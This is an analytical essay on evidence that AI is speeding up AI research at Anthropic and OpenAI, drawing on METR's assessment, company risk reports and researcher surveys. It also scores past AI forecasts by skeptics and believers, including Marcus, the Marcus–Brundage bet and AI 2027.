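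Outsiders can check very little of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be too generous, since uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints METR's text in German, warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Still, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their finding is unlikely to just reflect their expectations.

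METR also listed reasons it might be wrong. The index focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may have improved less at other work. In Wu and colleagues' model, AI can likewise get better at AI research benchmarks without becoming much more useful to the economy. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index had sometimes understated how much a new model could do in practice.

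The results look much less dramatic when other developers are included. Epoch AI tracks the best public score on its index, whichever company achieved it, and finds a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign that the pace doubled in late 2025. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can improve quickly for a while by copying methods that others have shown to work, but catching up becomes a weaker explanation once the company is in front.

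METR's estimate depends partly on unreleased models, which public scores leave out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three recent unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

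The pace of progress can double without AI doing the research. Epoch AI also found that progress on its index became 90% faster in April 2024, about when developers began to rely on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The AI agents of 2024 could do very little research, so a new way of training models must have been enough to cause the speedup. METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace therefore deserves more confidence than its explanation of that pace.

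### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's own estimates were lower in the summer. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe AI had doubled its speed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction, because its best tests of the relevant abilities no longer distinguished between models.

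METR read both the public report and a private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. METR said the company had relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

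Anthropic's figures then rose quickly. In September it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card (the document that describes a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5. Its estimate in the card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

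Cotra (2026) explains that definition in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet it, Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI has to be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

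If only past progress counts, it is less clear than she suggests that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's confidence interval starts at 1.5, and if the earlier rate was unusually low, the ratio is misleadingly high. But the definition also covers progress Anthropic expects, and a company whose estimate has gone from under 2 to nearly 2 in three months has good reason to expect more than 2. Her extrapolation assumes much more, because an acceleration compounds only if the loop keeps getting stronger or is already strong enough to sustain itself.

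METR criticised Anthropic's August report for understating the acceleration of AI research, even though a company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to exaggerate how fast it is improving. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints the full response from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its threshold, "in the coming weeks".

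### What researchers report about themselves

The largest claims about AI's effect on research come from the people doing the research. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

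The gap between 12 times for individuals and about twice for the company may arise partly because the steps that AI doesn't speed up hold back the rest. Employees may also be answering different questions without realising it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean AI was as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings and when thinking, and calls this very unlikely. Someone who reports a fourfold gain may only mean that AI does some tasks four times faster, or does extra work that nobody would have bothered with before.

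Answers to a survey by METR (2026) depended heavily on how the question was worded. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast, but put the increase in its value at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. When the same question was asked about different dates, respondents recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025, estimated 2 times for March 2026 and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. Surveys like this can show a change in how people feel about their tools, but they can be wrong even about whether the tools speed up work. In METR's own trial, programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

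Code is easier to count, and Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much of it per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, estimated what a similar increase in merged code would mean for a researcher's total output. Under standard economic assumptions, every model he considered showed coding agents alone more than doubling that output. His result agrees well with METR's later estimate, but he assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. The assumption could be badly wrong, because in the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, coding activity grew six times as much as software releases.

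### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published more data than Anthropic, and its index shows much less acceleration. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's November update put progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on its own version of the ECI, compared with Epoch's figure of 14. That is 17% faster, but even this difference may not be real, because OpenAI's models score higher on its version than on Epoch's.

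Over the same period, the typical OpenAI researcher's agents went from doing the equivalent of half a working day each day in May to 5.7 days' work by October. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day. Agents' working time rose elevenfold, but the index showed little or no visible increase. The agents may have been doing work that was not holding research back. The index may also not yet reflect a recent acceleration, because it measures finished models, and a model released in the autumn depends on research from months before.

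OpenAI said in September that experiments per researcher had reached a record, but cautioned that its computing power had also grown a lot. It expected chips and the tasks hardest to automate to become more important bottlenecks. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what its agents wrote.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the core ideas for two recent models had come from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports the answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the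 main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

This is good evidence that people still supply most of the originality at OpenAI, though researchers may be inclined to give themselves too much credit. It is little help in judging speed, because research goes faster if agents test a person's idea in a day instead of a week, even if every idea is human. One researcher said he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Asked another question, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. This shows that they value the new model highly, but not how much it speeds up research.

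Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a different measure, log-perplexity, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It measures how badly a pretrained model predicts the next token on average, so lower is better. On a set of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models started to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Scores improved much faster in 2026, but Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. He says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

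Pachocki's measure tracks only progress in pretraining. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though reasoning models transformed what AI could do in that time. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. In 2026, by contrast, pretraining improved sharply but OpenAI's index kept to roughly its usual pace. Anyone following only one of the two measures would have missed a large change.

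Pachocki thinks that AI could produce many basic advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. He bases this on having watched OpenAI's models suddenly solve one open mathematical problem after another. He admits that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. A program can check a proof with little computation, but a new training method may work at a small scale and fail at a large one, so testing it properly can take weeks and a great many chips. The last two rows of the table cover this case, in which extra AI researchers help much less.

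### Rising spending and missing data

The main alternative explanation for the acceleration is faster growth in spending. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, and that their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed. Ball describes skeptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who responded to METR's report by complaining that it lacked rigour or observing that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

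These points conflict with METR's findings less than they seem to. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments, data, staff and AI agents. Spending on agents fits both explanations, because agents are AI doing research and the computing power they use costs a lot. If Anthropic spends ten times as much on agents and its research goes twice as fast, an economist can attribute the speedup to rising inputs and METR can attribute it to AI.

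Progress that depends on ever larger budgets will slow down when investors stop increasing them, whereas a loop that sustains itself would continue on a fixed budget. Researchers cannot tell which is happening from measurements of total pace, such as Anthropic's index. They would need to know how much progress a company gets from each extra dollar, chip and hour of agent time, and whether that return is rising or falling. Wu and colleagues list quantities that AI companies could measure and feasibly share.

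Naam thinks Anthropic is irresponsible to keep its evidence secret while telling the public that AI may soon double its pace of progress. He wants the companies to compete on openness, and thinks OpenAI is leading, with Google starting to follow. McCandlish's defence is reasonable for anything that would reveal how Anthropic trains its models, but less convincing for summary figures, such as how often agents succeed or how quickly spending on them is growing. OpenAI has published both, and a rival could learn very little from them about how to build a better model.

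## How well skeptics and believers have predicted so far

Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year follows many earlier AI forecasts, and enough of their dates have passed to compare skeptics with believers. A prediction is worth scoring if the forecaster made it in advance, gave a date and defined success, and if someone else can judge it. Few famous predictions meet all these conditions.

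### Marcus's predictions

Marcus counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He writes that AGI didn't arrive, GPT-5 still hallucinated, agents were unreliable, and few AI companies apart from Nvidia made a profit. He graded the predictions himself, and a word like "unreliable" is open to interpretation, but a stricter judge would probably accept most of these claims.

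How much credit Marcus deserves depends on how many people expected something else. Musk had predicted AGI for 2025, but even "AI 2027" forecast a later date, so betting against it was safe. Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage (described below) by the end of 2025. In a copy of Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* from that September, traders on the prediction market gave a 28% chance that AI would manage more than four. They thought he was probably right, although the year was already two thirds over.

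His predictions for 2026 are a mixture:

- No AGI in 2026 or 2027. This was safe by his own account, since he doubted that many people would publicly disagree.
- Home robots would be "all demo and very little product". This is fairly specific, and the long record of late robots made it likely.
- Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI would escalate. Without a number, this can hardly fail.
- The backlash against AI would grow, and AI would be an issue in the American midterm elections for the first time.
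- People would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble. This was the boldest.

Marcus's prediction about the bubble looks poor so far, because investment and revenue rose steeply in 2026. Zvi mentions a large market fall in November. Marcus had also written that valuations might rise before they fell, so no share price in 2026 could have proved him wrong. He added that he expected this year's predictions to do worse than last year's.

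Gary Marcus's best-known forecast is the title of his 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". It gives no date or measure, so nobody can strictly score it. But METR's time horizon has risen from about 30 seconds for the best model of that year to about a working week, and anyone who took the title to mean that progress was about to stop was badly misled.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The best-designed test between the two sides is a bet made in December 2024 by Marcus and Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Both agree that doing eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

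- Four tasks are ones that ordinary adults might manage: following a new film, including its twists and jokes; doing the same with a new novel; writing obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts; and learning almost any new video game within hours.
- Two need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and producing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who may not be a programmer.
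- Four are at the limit of human ability: Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays, Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turning proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

One system doesn't have to do every task, but the two men ruled out using ten completely separate systems. A panel of judges decides the outcome, and may count a task as feasible if it would take about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

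If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At those odds Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, his estimated chance was 17% on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, based on 54 forecasters. The odds are better evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's, as stated in a note added to the bet.

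At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had done more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none had done any. Since then, Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have provided good evidence for the video game task, though those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Models also now routinely translate their own proofs into Lean, but the bet requires them to translate other people's proofs. A later clarification suggests testing this on 20 papers from different fields, with no failures allowed.

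Whether the discovery task counts as completed depends on how the judges interpret "little or no human involvement". Alpöge chose the direction of the Riemann proof, so the Navier–Stokes result is the stronger candidate. Zvi reports in *AI #191* that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027.

Literature is the biggest obstacle to Brundage winning his bet with Marcus. In late November, Zvi still described AI systems as remarkably bad at writing. If they fail at both books and screenplays, they have to pass all eight remaining tasks, several of which allow no invented facts. Marcus probably still has the better side of the bet, but he could win it because AI wrote dull screenplays, even if it transformed mathematics in the same year.

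### Achievements that came sooner than expected

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which Williams cites as evidence against the skeptics. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* says models solved five of the six problems. The Riemann proof followed sixteen months later.

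One surprise doesn't show that a forecaster is bad, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But the Brier score, a common way of marking forecasts, makes such an error expensive:

penalty = (probability given − result)², where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

The superforecasters' penalty was 0.95. Someone who had given the gold medal a 20% chance would have received a penalty of 0.64, which is 0.31 lower. On Marcus's prediction about the ten tasks, a forecaster at Manifold's 28% received a penalty of 0.08, and one at 5%, who was nearly certain that Marcus was right, received almost none. It takes about four successes like that to offset the extra 0.31 from the superforecasters' single mistake.

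Experts in the subject were surprised too. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt mocked predictions that AI would soon do everyone's job, and the argument led him to bet against AI's ability to write a paper good enough for a prestigious mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than teams of trained people at forecasting world events is still open. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. The Forecasting Research Institute's July analysis suggested that AI had matched superforecasters. AI would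 have to improve further to disprove the prediction, but not by much.

### Promises that came late

Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists is the standard example of a believer's mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts it as a miss, along with three forecasts for 2025: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human. Of the ledger's five settled forecasts, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. But the ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably less accurate than average.

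Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce is the hardest to judge, because even a single agent might count. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a report that Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and rely on AI agents, then dropped the plan. Agents clearly do useful work at AI companies, but that isn't what most people understood Altman to mean.

In 2022 Musk expected AGI by 2029, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet against him in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. He later moved his date, saying that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this prediction "mostly false" because AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

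The same review marks two more specific forecasts as false. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as the ability to prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. Aidan McLau, an AI researcher, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem that year. A different kind of model solved one about eight months after his deadline. His forecast failed, but it was much closer to what happened in 2026 than a confident prediction that no model would solve one.

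Believers can also point to "What 2026 Looks Like", which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly everything right, though its writer, Scott Alexander, is one of his co-authors. It lists three errors. Kokotajlo expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in late 2022. And the growth he expected in AI-generated propaganda didn't happen, so in that case AI affected society less than he predicted.

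### AI 2027 against its own timetable

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described what would happen in each part of 2025, 2026 and 2027, so readers can check the scenario against events. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but each author's median was later. Both can be true because a forecast with a long tail of late dates peaks before its midpoint. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, even though vaguer statements are more likely to be true.

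An early outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found the world about one month behind the scenario in September 2025, but noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. The authors have since compared events with the scenario three times:

| When | Result |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures |
| August 2026 | Roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace |
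| November 2026 | AI's contribution to AI research five months *ahead*, if METR is right about Anthropic |

The clearest miss in AI Futures Project's February review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was on schedule when compared with the scenario's underlying model, but a third too slow when compared with the graph originally published, which contained an error.

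In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported some larger misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, as the scenario predicted it would, and the biggest error was expecting the public to care much more about AI than a survey showed. The update also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks. One of these was the failed SWE-bench prediction, so part of the improvement since February may come from grading a different set of questions.

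*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) has the latest comparison, though not a new overall grade. Starting from METR's assessment of Anthropic, it concludes that AI alone has made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reached five months later. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, Anthropic's lead over the scenario would shrink and might disappear.

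Their own forecasting model had also been wrong, this time because its forecast was too cautious. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November at under 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The size of that revision is a reason to take METR's evidence seriously and to allow for another revision in either direction.

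### How dates for AGI have moved

Forecasters who give dates for "AGI" usually answer different questions. The Metaculus figures come from the site's July 2026 question list, and the expert panel's come from the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI for which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for their work | Late 2029, then mid-2028 in April 2026 |
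| Kokotajlo | AI for which a company would rather fire all its researchers than do without it | About the end of 2028 in August 2026, then 2027 in November |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a Turing test, a language-reasoning test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes a harder Turing test and tests of knowledge and coding, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
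| Expert panel | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The first change in the table comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions. A system could replace every researcher at OpenAI and still be unable to assemble a model car. One that did most office jobs very well would fail the panel's test if it were mediocre at just one. The panel may also be too pessimistic, since the institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

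"AI 2027" pushed its dates back during 2025, even though AI won its Olympiad gold medal that year. These are compatible because progress can be much faster than superforecasters expected and still slower than the "AI 2027" scenario. Each group should revise from its own earlier forecast.

Believers also disagree with each other. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, roughly meaning AI that matches Nobel laureates in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this in testable form and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true, but praised the company for making a prediction at all.

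### Capability and impact compared

People often say that skeptics have been worse than believers at predicting what AI can do, but better at predicting its effects. The table includes only forecasts with reasonably clear results.

| Prediction | Side | Result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | |
| 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Skeptical | Happened | Public result |
| AI won't write a top mathematics paper (Litt) | Skeptical | Conceded in 2026 | The forecaster |
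| At most four of the ten bet tasks by the end of 2025 (Marcus) | Skeptical | Right | The forecaster |
| AI smarter than any human in 2025 (Musk) | Believer | Mostly false | Outsider |
| 60% chance of a Millennium problem in 2025 (McLau) | Believer | Didn't happen until 2026 | Outsider |
| AI beats people at Diplomacy in 2025 (Kokotajlo) | Believer | Happened in 2022 | A co-author |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 (AI 2027) | Believer | 74.5% | The forecasters |
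| **Impact** | | | |
| No more need to train radiologists (Hinton) | Believer | Wrong | Outsider |
| AI writes 90% of code in 2025 (Amodei) | Believer | Wrong | Outsider |
| More AI-generated propaganda (Kokotajlo) | Believer | Wrong | A co-author |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 (AI 2027) | Believer | Apparently wrong | The forecasters |
| $18 billion of revenue for the leading company in 2025 (AI 2027) | Believer | About $20 billion | The forecasters |

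Believers were right about AI capability no more often than skeptics, but their errors were smaller. McLau was wrong by months, while the superforecasters gave odds of 42 to 1 against something that happened.

The claim about impact is even weaker, because no skeptic appears in that half of the table. Skeptics look good there mainly because believers' predictions failed. Marcus did make a dated forecast about the economy, the 2025 peak, but it is doing badly. Acemoglu's 0.66% forecast covers ten years, most of which are still to come. Revenue is also an exception to the believers' failures. "AI 2027" predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion a year in 2026, and Anthropic had reportedly passed that by August.

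A better fit for these cases is that forecasters tended to be too slow to predict that AI would manage a particular task anyone could check, and too quick to predict that it would change a whole occupation or surpass people at everything. SWE-bench is an exception, and because this pattern comes from looking back at the results, it needs testing on new predictions.

Twelve forecasts are a small sample, and they are here because people remembered them. They also aren't independent, since one advance in training can determine whether several of them come true. Someone who guessed on five yes-or-no predictions by flipping a coin would get at least four right 19% of the time.

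*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows a better way to collect evidence. For each of five kinds of task, it names one that its author thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. If she is well calibrated, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. But a prediction about a mathematics journal that had seemed clearly settled turned out to be ambiguous when she checked it, and she did much of the scoring with help from the AI models she was making predictions about.
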